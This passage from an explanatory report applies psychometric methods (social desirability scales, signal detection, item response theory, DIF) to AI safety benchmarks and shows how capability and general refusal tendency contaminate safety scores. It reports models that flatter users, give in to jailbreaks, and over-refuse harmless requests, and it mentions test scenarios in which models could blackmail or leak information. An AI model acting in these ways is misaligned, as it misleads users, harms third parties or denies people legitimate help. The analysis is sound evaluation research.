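The best-known example is the K scale of the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a long true/false questionnaire for assessing mental disorders. Paul Meehl and Starke Hathaway introduced the scale in the 1940s. Its 30 items detect defensiveness, such as denying ordinary worries and faults. Clinicians add a person's full K score to two symptom scales and a fraction of it to three others. For instance, a frank patient with 20 points on the schizophrenia scale and a K score of 10 gets a corrected total of 30, as does a defensive patient with 10 points and a K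 score of 20.

Someone may deny having worries because they have few, and the correction then raises a healthy person's symptom scores. A restructured version of the MMPI published in 2008 keeps a form of the K scale as a warning sign but no longer adds it to the symptom scores.

Employers have used social desirability scales in a similar way, lowering the personality scores of applicants who claim too many virtues. A typical item is "I have never lied in my life", which few people can truthfully claim. Other items are milder, such as never swearing, and many conscientious people can truthfully agree with them.

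Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss pooled the research in *Role of social desirability in personality testing for personnel selection: The red herring* (1996). Social desirability scores did not predict job performance, and they were related to real differences in emotional stability and conscientiousness. Correcting Big Five scores for social desirability left their correlations with job performance intact. Arithmetically, such a correction should have little effect. If conscientiousness correlates .20 with performance and .30 with a social desirability scale that is unrelated to performance, the correction raises the first correlation only to .21.

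Applicants may still fake despite this result. The correction may have failed because the scale mixes faking with real virtue and can't remove one without the other. *Liar! Liar! (when Stakes are Higher)* (Dunlop, Bourdage and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which people with high social desirability scores had more desirable traits, judging by their behavior and by reports from people who knew them well. According to ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026), correcting scores with such scales often fails to improve validity and may reduce it.

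### Separating skill from bias

Signal detection scoring uses items for which "yes" is the wrong answer, instead of a second questionnaire. Suppose two people watch videos of smiles, half of them forced, and say which are forced. A person's hit rate is the share of forced smiles they call forced, and their false alarm rate is the share of genuine smiles they call forced.

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
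|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | .80 | .40 | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Second person | .60 | .20 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

A builder who counted only hits would rate the first person higher, and one who counted only false alarms would prefer the second. In fact they are equally good at telling forced smiles from genuine ones, but the first is readier to call a smile forced. The formulas are:

sensitivity = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

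bias = −½ × [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so .50 becomes 0, .60 becomes 0.25 and .80 becomes 0.84. The first person's sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1, and the second's is 0.25 − (−0.84), which is the same. A negative bias means the person tends to say "forced".

The formulas assume that every smile seems forced to some degree. To both people, forced smiles seem more forced than genuine ones, by 1.1 standard deviations on average. The first person says "forced" even when the impression is fairly weak, while the second says it only when the impression is stronger. The formulas also assume that impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for both kinds of smile. If this is wrong, some skill can end up in the bias score and some bias in the skill score.

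This measures a tendency better than a single total does, because it scores skill separately. The same method could separate an AI model's skill at recognizing harmful requests from its general readiness to refuse. But the formulas don't guarantee that the two scores will be uncorrelated across people, or that the bias score will be unrelated to g.

### Over-claiming

In *The Over-Claiming Technique: Measuring Self-Enhancement Independent of Ability*, Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003) used signal detection to measure how much people exaggerate. Their questionnaire asks people to rate, from 0 to 6, how familiar they are with 150 names, events, books and other things, 30 of which don't exist. A similar questionnaire that Dunlop and colleagues describe includes the real eruption of Vesuvius and a made-up "Troisdorf catastrophe".

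Sensitivity measures knowledge, and bias, with its sign reversed, measures over-claiming. Paulhus and colleagues calculated both by counting any rating above 0 as a "yes". They then repeated the calculation for each higher cutoff and averaged the results.

Among 137 students, knowledge predicted IQ test scores well (standardized coefficient of .52) and over-claiming predicted them weakly (.17). Over-claiming also predicted narcissism (.35) and how much other members of a discussion group thought the person bragged and showed off (also .35). In a second study, telling students that some items were invented made them claim less, but narcissists still claimed more than others. In a third, 76 students claimed more when told to make a good impression.

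Over-claiming is less independent of ability than the subtitle suggests. The .17 is its coefficient with knowledge held constant, and the over-claiming and knowledge scores correlated .21. These figures imply a simple correlation of about .28 between over-claiming and IQ (.17 + .52 × .21), which is higher than the correlation between openness and g.

The scoring helps explain this. Suppose two people each claim to know 20 percent of the invented items, but one recognizes 80 percent of the real ones and the other 50 percent. By the simplest standard, they exaggerate equally. But the over-claiming score is the average of z(hits) and z(false alarms), which is 0 for the more knowledgeable person and −0.42 for the other, so knowing more makes a person look more boastful. Paulhus and colleagues considered counting only false alarms but rejected this because false alarms often correlate substantially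 with hits.

Other researchers have had trouble confirming that the score measures exaggeration. Ludeke and Makransky, in *Does the Over-Claiming Questionnaire measure over-claiming?*, compared 704 adults' self-descriptions of personality and ability with reports from people who knew them and with their ability test results. They found minimal support for the questionnaire. *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* contradicts the link with narcissism, one of those three traits. *Bible Overclaiming and Intimate Partner Violence* lists several rival explanations of over-claiming, including self-enhancement, errors of judgment and cognitive ability, and notes that a test of them all found no strong evidence for any one.

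Results for applicants are also mixed. In 2011 Bing and colleagues found that over-claiming indicated faking when students imagined applying to a university. In 2015 Feeney and Goffin found almost no sign of this when people imagined applying for a job in a shop. The results may differ because both studies asked about academic knowledge, which could help someone get into a university but is unlikely to help them get a job in a shop.

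Dunlop and colleagues tested this explanation with items chosen to suit the job. Among 519 firefighter applicants, those who over-claimed more also showed other signs of faking. In an experiment with 252 people, a simulated job application increased over-claiming more when the items were relevant to the job. In another, with 259 people, over-claiming during a simulated selection process predicted deviant behavior afterwards. Diedenhofen, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Detecting Applicant Faking With a Context-Specific Overclaiming Questionnaire* that earlier studies had ignored whether the items fitted the job.

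Over-claiming is probably a better sign of faking when the items are relevant to the job. But such items, like forced-choice items, may favor able applicants, who could guess that some items are invented and claim to know only the real ones.

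## What AI safety benchmarks have been found to measure

Some AI safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, others are only weakly related to it, and several partly measure how readily a model refuses requests of any kind. Researchers learned this by giving many models the same benchmarks and comparing the scores. Robert Thorndike used a similar method to study the George Washington test in 1936.

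### The capability component

The question became prominent in 2024 with *Safetywashing*, by Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. To get one number for each model's capability, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. They put the benchmarks on a common scale and then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total that spreads the models out as far as possible. This total, the capability component, explained 70.8 percent of the variance in the scores. A large Mixtral model scored 4.85 on it, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

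They then ranked the models on capability and on each safety benchmark, and correlated the two rankings. These are some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts | .89 |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations correctly | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
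| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | .33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favoring stereotypes | .29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safety training | −.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | Not knowing things that help make biological weapons | −.88 |

About half the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Ren and colleagues called correlations below .40 low. Capability benchmarks correlated .68 with one another on average, so QuALITY, ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlate with capability at least as strongly as a typical capability benchmark does. QuALITY is in the table because researchers use it in experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors.

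The low correlations are less certain. With 26 models, a correlation of .33 is compatible with true values from about −.07 to .64, so Discrim-Eval could depend considerably on capability.

Ren and colleagues worried mostly about high positive correlations, which let developers present capability as safety. But a correlation of −.88 shows as much dependence on capability as one of .88. WMDP is a multiple-choice knowledge test with the score reversed, so wrong answers count as safe. That is reasonable, since its builders wanted to measure dangerous knowledge.

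ETHICS resembles a test of maximal performance in people. It tests whether a model can tell which behavior is wrong, and more capable models do better. The sycophancy benchmark is closer to a test of typical performance, since it records what a model tends to do. In people, asking about habits instead of setting problems removed most of the correlation with g, but the sycophancy benchmark still has a correlation of −.67 with capability, meaning that more capable models flatter users more. *Safetywashing* therefore warns against assuming that a benchmark of tendencies is independent of capability without measuring the correlation.

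Two halves of the same benchmark can correlate with capability in opposite directions. BBQ tests for social bias with questions about short passages. In the first half, the passage doesn't contain the answer, and the model should say so instead of falling back on a stereotype. In the second half, the passage gives the answer. Scores on the first half correlated −.37 with capability and scores on the second .77, presumably because the second half mainly tests reading comprehension. BBQ's builders included the second half for comparison, but Ren and colleagues criticize developers, including Google DeepMind, for reporting it as a safety result.

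*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, by Meera Desai and colleagues, found the problem again in scores that average the two halves. Across 53 models, BBQ accuracy was more closely related to reasoning benchmarks than to other bias benchmarks, by .15 on average (95 percent interval .07 to .23). The comprehension half may partly explain this, but the other half also takes some reasoning. One item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may have failed to notice that the passage doesn't say. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model.

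### How a scoring rule lets capability in

The clearest example in *Safetywashing* concerns calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model that is 70 percent confident is right 70 percent of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between a model's stated probabilities and what turned out to be true. In the simplest case, where a model has the same confidence c in every answer and is right a proportion p of the time, this is:

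Brier score = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error, and the second depends only on accuracy. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and another 60 percent, and each always states exactly that confidence. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are .09 and .24. Lower scores are better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated.

Among chat models, calibration as measured by the Brier score correlated .96 with accuracy on a test of academic knowledge. When Ren and colleagues used only the first term of the score (in a version that averages over different levels of confidence), the correlation fell to .20. Both correlations used the same answers from the same models, so the scoring rule accounts for the whole difference. The Brier score can still be used to compare ways of calibrating a single model, if the model's accuracy stays the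 same.

This remedy is more direct than a residual score because it removes a known part of the formula instead of subtracting an imperfect measure of capability. But few safety scores can be divided so neatly.

### Does the correlation describe the benchmark or its history?

Developers have been making models more capable and improving their safety training at the same time. A benchmark could therefore correlate with capability because newer models have more of both, even if capability has no effect on the answers. Conversely, if developers began removing knowledge of weapons from their best models, WMDP's correlation with capability would shrink even though its questions had stayed the same.

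Base models offer a partial test of this objection. They have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as chat assistants, which is when developers do most of their safety training. Among 27 base models, the correlation with capability was .70 for TruthfulQA and −.66 for sycophancy, close to the figures for chat models. Safety training is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for those two correlations. This conclusion does not extend to refusal benchmarks, because models learn to refuse largely during safety training.

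Desai and colleagues divided their models into 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later. Their main findings held in both groups, so the results aren't limited to one generation of models. The split does less to answer the objection, because the more capable models within each group may also have had more safety training.

Comparing the same model across languages avoids much of this difficulty. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages, giving 100 model-language combinations. Models that did better on a general knowledge test gave in to fewer attacks (a correlation of −.47) and scored higher on cultural sensitivity (.84). The researchers then subtracted each model's average and each language's average to see whether a model that was unusually knowledgeable in a particular language was also unusually safe in it. The correlations shrank to −.03 and .23.

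Most of the original relationship therefore came from differences between whole models and between whole languages, which could have many explanations besides capability. For example, the models on average answered slightly fewer knowledge questions correctly in German than in Spanish (86.2 and 87.7 percent), but attacks also succeeded less often in German (43.9 and 48.3 percent). However, removing the model and language averages also removes most of the variation in knowledge scores, and random error in what remains would push the correlations toward zero.

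*Safety, or Just Capability?*, by Youting Wang and colleagues, reports how about 40 models from 12 developers did on a jailbreak test and a set of fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Within the six developers that had at least four models, the correlation between capability and safety was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, averaging .26 for the jailbreak test and −.14 for the scenarios. Among models of similar capability, safety depended a good deal on the developer.

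So the objection is at least partly right. A benchmark's correlation with capability depends on which models are tested, so researchers have to measure it again as training methods change, which *Safetywashing* also recommends. A high correlation is still a practical warning, because anyone comparing the tested models on their safety scores would largely be comparing their capability.

### Benchmarks for AI agents

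Wang and colleagues mainly studied benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as email and web browsers to carry out tasks. They ran four of these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They also measured the models' knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

One of the four, R-Judge, shows a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each was safe or unsafe. There are several ways to score the answers, and they gave very different correlations with knowledge among 20 models:

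| R-Judge score | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (the official score) | .76 | .62 |
| Balanced accuracy | .71 | .49 |
| Specificity | .16 | .07 |

Specificity is the share of harmless records that the model calls safe, and recall is the share of unsafe records that it calls unsafe. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are correct.

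The official score has a serious flaw. A program that answered "unsafe" every time, without reading anything, would catch all the unsafe records. Since 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, its precision would be .527, and its F1 would be:

2 × .527 × 1 / (.527 + 1) = .690

That score is higher than those of five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The model o3-mini recognized 97 percent of the harmless records, more than any other model, but its F1 was only .702. The program's balanced accuracy is .50, the same as guessing.

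Balanced accuracy is closer to a measure of skill than specificity is. Specificity, like a false alarm rate in signal detection, mixes skill with a general readiness to give one answer. A program that always answered "safe" would have a perfect specificity of 1. It would therefore be a mistake to prefer specificity for its low correlation with knowledge. More capable models should be better at spotting danger in a record of someone else's actions, so a builder who wants to know whether models can recognize danger should expect a correlation like .71.

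The correlation of .16 is also a reason to be cautious about small samples, because specificity had correlated .85 with MMLU among the first nine models. If the true correlation were near .16, nine randomly chosen models would rarely give a figure as high as .85, so the first nine were probably unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, another of the four benchmarks, disappear when they added models. Specificity on R-Judge correlated −.64 with safety on AgentHarm among seven models and .02 among 18. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, the correlation was at least .50 in either direction about a quarter of the time.

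AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and records how much of each task they complete. An agent that tries to do harm and fails therefore counts as safe, so low capability can make a model look safer. Of the 18 models with results on the three most widely run benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored as the safest on AgentHarm. It also labeled nearly every R-Judge record unsafe and had a balanced accuracy of .52.

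AgentHarm nevertheless agreed well with the jailbreak test, correlating .72 with it among 19 models after Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA. The adjustment probably changed little, because knowledge correlated only .08 with the jailbreak test. It also could not remove the effect of skill at using tools, which neither MMLU nor GPQA measures.

The .72 correlation is evidence of convergent validity, since both tests measure whether a model goes along with harmful requests. The estimate is not very precise, with a 95 percent interval from .17 to .97. It also leaves out two models that couldn't complete AgentHarm's tasks in the required format. If both had scored .90 for safety, the interval would have included zero. The correlation is not evidence that AgentHarm measures safety in general, because AgentHarm scores correlated only .13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

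### Refusing harmless requests

A model can do well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing many requests of all kinds. It might, for instance, refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Researchers call this over-refusal and have built benchmarks to measure it, using harmless requests that look harmful.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, studied over-refusal on the largest scale so far. They ran eight safety benchmarks with more than 5,000 items on 192 models. For the 134 models with complete results, they estimated a separate ability for each benchmark with item response theory and then looked for common factors. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance, and three explained 77 percent:

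- Refusal strictness covers HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, along with a set of harmful requests in unusual literary styles. OR-Bench-Hard, which consists of harmless requests that look harmful, is at the opposite end of this factor.
- Truthfulness covers TruthfulQA and, less obviously, another set of harmful requests called Do-Not-Answer.
- Contextual harm covers AdvBench, a further set of harmful requests, and a benchmark about health.

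The evidence for at least two factors is strong, but different statistical criteria disagree about the third.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores correlated .89 with each other, which is high convergent validity. But both correlated between −.67 and −.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, where a model scores well by answering harmless requests. The two sets of refusal scores therefore share between 45 and 59 percent of their variance with how often a model refuses harmless requests. A model could raise its average across typical safety benchmarks by becoming more cautious about everything.

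Desai and colleagues found the same inverse relationship with a partly different set of benchmarks. Of all the pairs of concepts in their study, across both safety and capability, refusal and over-refusal most needed to be treated as separate underlying abilities.

Over-refusal is a problem of discriminant validity that comparing safety scores with capability would not reveal. Similarly, emotional intelligence questionnaires were distinct from g but turned out to duplicate measures of personality and self-confidence. Whether it matters that a safety score reflects general caution depends on how the score is used. A company putting a model in a children's toy may be happy with one that refuses too much, but a hospital choosing a model to answer nurses' questions about overdoses needs one that can tell a dangerous request from an alarming but legitimate one.

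Signal detection scoring makes the difference visible. With invented figures for two models:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 95% | 60% | 1.4 | −0.9 |
| Second model | 85% | 20% | 1.9 | −0.1 |

A benchmark of harmful requests would rank the first model higher because it refuses more often, even though the second is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

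Averaging the benchmarks doesn't solve the problem. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard had an average correlation of −.18, so their scores partly cancel out when averaged. When the researchers reversed the scoring of OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation rose to .78, and 25 well-chosen items reproduced the combined ranking almost perfectly (.96). The reversed version is much more consistent, but it measures strictness, so a model that refused every request would get the highest possible score.

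Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included no capability benchmarks, so they could not measure how much any factor depends on capability. The truthfulness factor is the most likely to depend on it, because TruthfulQA correlated .81 with capability in a 2024 study. Truthfulness was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (.01), which would suggest that strictness has little to do with capability. This inference is loose because the two studies used different models and scored TruthfulQA differently.

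### Shared formats

Campbell and Fiske warned that test scores reflect the method of measurement as well as the trait, and this applies to AI benchmarks too. Desai and colleagues sorted reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks by whether they used multiple choice, compared a written answer with the correct one, or used another AI model as a judge. Benchmarks with the same format tended to rank models similarly, and sharing a format predicted this agreement about twice as strongly as sharing the concept they were supposed to measure (coefficients of .28 and .14).

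One multiple-choice refusal benchmark grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks instead of with refusal benchmarks where models write their answers. Choosing the safe option from a list is more like answering an exam question than refusing a real request. It resembles a situational judgment test in which people say what they should do. Scores on those tests also depended more on ability than scores on tests in which people said what they would do.

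Bias benchmarks showed the same pattern. Scores for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more highly than scores for gender bias from two different benchmarks. A low gender bias score on one benchmark is therefore limited evidence that a model will score low on another.

### When nearly every model passes

A benchmark can also seem independent of capability because it no longer distinguishes between models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed six safety benchmarks. On one of them, a set of hostile conversations that Anthropic collected, 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95 percent of the time. When scores are this close, chance failures and quirks of the judging can make up much of the variation, and the correlation with capability will tend to be low whatever the benchmark measures.

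Item response theory can separate high-scoring models based on which items they fail. But Spagliardi and colleagues caution that an item's estimated difficulty and discrimination depend on the set of models they tested. An item that separated models well one year may not separate them at all the next.

They mainly wanted to shorten safety tests. On the largest benchmark of harmful requests, they could choose as few as six of 5,694 items for each model and still reproduce the full ranking with a correlation of .91. A short test like this measures whatever the full one does, and it could depend even more on capability. The method favors items that separate models most sharply, and in a questionnaire contaminated by ability, those can be the items that depend most on ability. Both Spagliardi's and Fonseca Rivera's teams judged their short tests by how well they reproduced the full results, which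 would not reveal such a change. In WMDP, one of the six benchmarks, the items favored by this method would be the ones that best separate knowledgeable models from ignorant ones.

### Differential item functioning in HarmBench

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked whether HarmBench measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They used published results for 81 models on 398 items from HELM Safety, a Stanford leaderboard. They considered three of its other datasets but excluded them because models passed more than 90 percent of the items on each, leaving too little variation to analyze.

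HarmBench has 199 direct requests, 99 requests with a longer scenario around them, and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and tried to predict them from the rest. A statistical model with a separate ability for each type of request predicted the hidden answers better (an error of .258) than the best one with a single overall ability (.322). Copyright was the most distinct type, with correlations of .45 and .60 with the other two, which correlated .79 with each other. The researchers suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether a language model memorized it, while refusing to help with a crime depends on its training to refuse.

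They then compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models, using the Mantel-Haenszel procedure to match them on their estimated tendency to refuse. When they matched models on one overall score, 13 items showed differential item functioning (DIF). When they matched models separately within each type of item, only one did. With a second method, the corresponding counts were 17 and two.

It is tempting to conclude that the two developers' models behave alike once researchers separate the types of item, but the result doesn't establish this. Suppose a benchmark has 100 copyright items and 300 others, and compare typical models from two invented developers:

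| | Copyright items passed | Other items passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer's model | 90 | 190 | 280 |
| Second developer's model | 40 | 240 | 280 |

These models differ greatly on the copyright items when matched on the total score, so many of those items will show DIF. If the researcher matches on copyright scores instead, a model that passes 90 copyright items is compared only with others that pass about 90. The DIF disappears because the compared models have similar copyright scores, yet the first developer's models still refuse far more copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues make this point themselves. They had only 32 models, so they could also have missed small or moderate differences on single items.

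Their second comparison shows how much a matched analysis can leave out. Models available only through their developers' services averaged .78, and models that anyone can download averaged .51. None of the 398 items showed DIF between the two groups. The items worked similarly for models with the same overall score, but this does not explain why one group scored so much higher.

### Testing safety items by capability

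None of these comparisons grouped models by capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made both strong and weak models. Downloadable models may tend to be less capable than the others, but they also differ in who trained them and how.

Other recent DIF studies of AI benchmarks compare different groups. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares languages on capability benchmarks. On average, 48 percent of the items on a mathematics benchmark and 32 percent on MMLU functioned differently in another language than in English. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) compares families of models. There appears to be no published study that tests safety items for DIF between more and less capable models, the equivalent of the studies that compared people of high and low ability on personality questionnaires.

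Such a study would be fairly easy. HELM Safety publishes each model's result on every item, and many of the same models have published capability scores. A researcher could match the models on their HarmBench scores and use logistic regression to see whether capability still affects the chance of passing each item. Splitting 81 models into more and less capable halves would give larger groups than the 21 and 11 in the comparison of developers.

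Like any DIF analysis that matches on the test's own score, this one would miss any influence of capability that is equal across items. But it could find influences that the method in *Safetywashing* misses. For example, capability may help a model detect, and so refuse, a disguised request for a weapon, but also help it reproduce the text of a copyrighted song. If a benchmark contained both kinds of item, the two effects could cancel out, leaving the total score nearly uncorrelated with capability even though most items depended on it. A DIF analysis would flag both kinds of item, in opposite directions.

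## How AI models differ from human test takers

Most research on what safety benchmarks measure borrows its methods from psychology. Psychologists developed those methods for large samples of unrelated people whose traits change slowly. Researchers have far fewer AI models to test, many are closely related, and it isn't clear that models have stable traits.

### Small samples

A correlation of zero between a safety benchmark and capability means little if it comes from only 20 models. The 95 percent margin of error around an observed correlation of zero is:

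margin = tanh(1.96 / √(n − 3))

Here n is the number of independent test takers, and tanh is a function that converts the result back to the scale of correlations. For 20 models, 1.96 / √17 is .475, and the tanh of .475 is .44. The true correlation could therefore be anywhere from −.44 to .44, and capability could explain up to 19 percent of the variance in the safety scores. The table compares this with some larger samples:

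| Sample | Test takers | Margin around zero |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' models on R-Judge | 20 | ±.44 |
| Stewart and colleagues' models on HarmBench | 81 | ±.22 |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' models with complete results | 134 | ±.17 |
| MacCann and colleagues' students | 688 | ±.07 |

Item response theory (IRT) also needs large samples (*Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review of the field), but AI researchers usually have far more items than models. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reported simulations of answers under 18,000 conditions based on six benchmarks. In these simulations, classical estimation methods could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. Faster methods could still run, but they could give unreliable rankings and estimates of item properties when there were few models or the models'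 abilities weren't normally distributed.

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering its earlier answers, which is an advantage over testing people. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten answers to every prompt in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* In their simulation of models that differed on a single trait, the largest component explained 24 percent of the variance with one answer per prompt and 73 percent with ten. Repetition makes scores more reliable, so a safety score is less likely to look independent of capability just because of random error. But it doesn't shrink the margins in the table, because ten answers from one model still come from one test taker.

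### Related models

The formula for the margin assumes that test takers are independent, but models from one developer often share training data, and many models are copies of another model with some extra training. *LLM DNA* (2025) built a family tree of models from their behavior alone, and it consistently placed models from the same family together.

It is hard to say how many separate test takers a study of AI models has. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) asks whether a model with extra training is still the "same person". *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) asks what a representative sample of models would be. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models at the time, but they were not a random sample of any defined population.

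The 61 test takers in Zhang and colleagues' study were 16 models from five developers, most of them run at four settings that control how random the answers are. Two settings of the same model differed by .044 on average in estimated safety, compared with .465 for different models with similar failure rates. Of the 61 test takers, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, contrary to the usual expectation that safety training works best in English. Twenty of those 22 came from five models by two developers. Counting each model once gives 6 of 16, which is almost the same proportion but much weaker evidence.

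Survey researchers use a formula to estimate how many independent observations a sample of related ones is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of models in each family, and ρ is how strongly members of a family resemble each other. For a correlation between two scores, ρ is roughly the product of the two scores' within-family correlations. If a study has five families of four models, and safety scores and capability scores each correlate .70 between members of the same family, then ρ is .49 and the 20 models provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The margin of error around a correlation of zero grows from .44 to .70.

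*Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) made a similar calculation with real data. Five models judged whether software packages were relevant to cryptography, and the number of "yes" votes varied 3.1 times as much as it would have if the votes were independent. The five models were therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. This probably overstates the problem, because models also agree when they are all correct.

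Family resemblance can affect individual items too. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, by Qiaoyuan Zheng and Yiqu Yang, looked for differential item functioning (DIF) between five families of models on five capability benchmarks. The researchers started with 1,823 to 5,000 models per benchmark, but to compare rankings they kept only one model per family from each uploader (a person or organization), which left 204 to 673. They also split the uploaders into two halves and analyzed each separately. Between 32 and 39 percent of the items in the top fifth for DIF in one half were also in the top fifth in the other, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

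Zheng and Yang then rescored the models using only the items with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed (rank correlations of .90 to .95), but many closely matched models swapped places. Among pairs of models from different families that had scored within one percentage point of each other, 31 to 47 percent swapped on four of the five benchmarks, compared with 11 to 25 percent when random sets of items were used. A model's narrow lead may therefore depend on which items the benchmark's builders happened to include.

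All of this strengthens the lesson from psychology that a low correlation with ability is weak evidence of independence. However, related models can also be useful, because a researcher can compare two versions of a model that differ only in one known piece of training. This is a cleaner comparison than psychologists can make between two people.

### Finding clean items

To compare refusals of 315 harmful prompts across ten languages, Zhang and colleagues needed anchor items that worked the same way in every language. The standard method, which repeatedly removes items with DIF, left them with no usable anchors, because a prompt could work the same way in one pair of languages but not in another.

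They therefore devised their own method. They dropped prompts that models answered safely less than 5 percent or more than 95 percent of the time, measured how differently each remaining prompt worked in English and each other language, and kept the 40 with the smallest average difference. Their statistical model still allowed these 40 to differ slightly between languages.

The anchors were better than the other prompts but not clean. A second method of detecting DIF flagged the average anchor in three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for other prompts. The researchers also simulated data in which they knew which prompts had DIF. The table gives the percentage of the 40 chosen anchors that had it:

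| Prompts with DIF | Equal numbers harder and easier | Mix estimated from the real data | All harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 17.3% | 33.8% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 27.0% | 60.4% |

When half the prompts had DIF in the same direction, the method did worse than picking anchors at random. The results in the middle column are more encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues estimated the mix in that column using the same anchors, so they treat these results only as a consistency check.

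The last column is the most relevant to capability. If capability makes a safe answer more likely on most prompts, a method that selects typical prompts may mostly pick ones that depend on capability.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used a different method with about 100 models, choosing as anchors the quarter of items whose difficulty rankings changed least between languages. This method can't detect an influence shared by all items either, because the rankings stay the same if every item becomes harder by the same amount. As with personality questionnaires, test builders need outside evidence that their anchors are free of such an influence, and neither study had any.

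### Giving models human tests

Researchers have also given AI models personality questionnaires, whose scores depend little on ability when people take them. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) reports that people use the models' results to compare AI systems and to support claims about how to govern them.

AI models often fail to give valid answers to questions written for people. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *AIPsychoBench*, gave six models unaltered questions from human psychological scales and got valid answers to only 70 percent of them. The figure ranged from 50 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 87 percent for Gemini 2.0. In many of the other cases, the model gave a neutral answer or replied that an AI doesn't do things like go to parties. On 43 of 112 subscales, scores in other languages also differed from the English ones by 5 to 20 percent of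 the maximum score.

A more serious problem is that language models don't answer reversed items the way people do. People who agree with "I work hard" usually disagree with the reversed item, "I am lazy". *GYROval* (2026) cites correlations between ordinary and reversed items of −.69 to −.82 in people but .61 to .81 in models. The models that agree most with "I work hard" also tend to agree most with "I am lazy". Response biases like this account for 81 to 90 percent of the variance in models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 percent in people's. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) conclude that the apparent psychological profiles of large language models are largely a measurement artifact.

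Reversing half the items still cancels out much of this bias, but there may be little left to measure. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality and concluded that researchers can't apply human tests to models without adapting them.

Perhaps the tests fail because they ask about human traits. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) investigated this with 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers produced five scales with reliabilities of at least .93.

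Contreras then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of them, and three AI models rated them all. The table shows how well the different measures agreed:

| Scale | What high scorers are like | Self-report and human ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | Adapt to the user and engage | .18 | .59 |
| Deference | Stay in scope, withhold judgment | −.10 | .25 |
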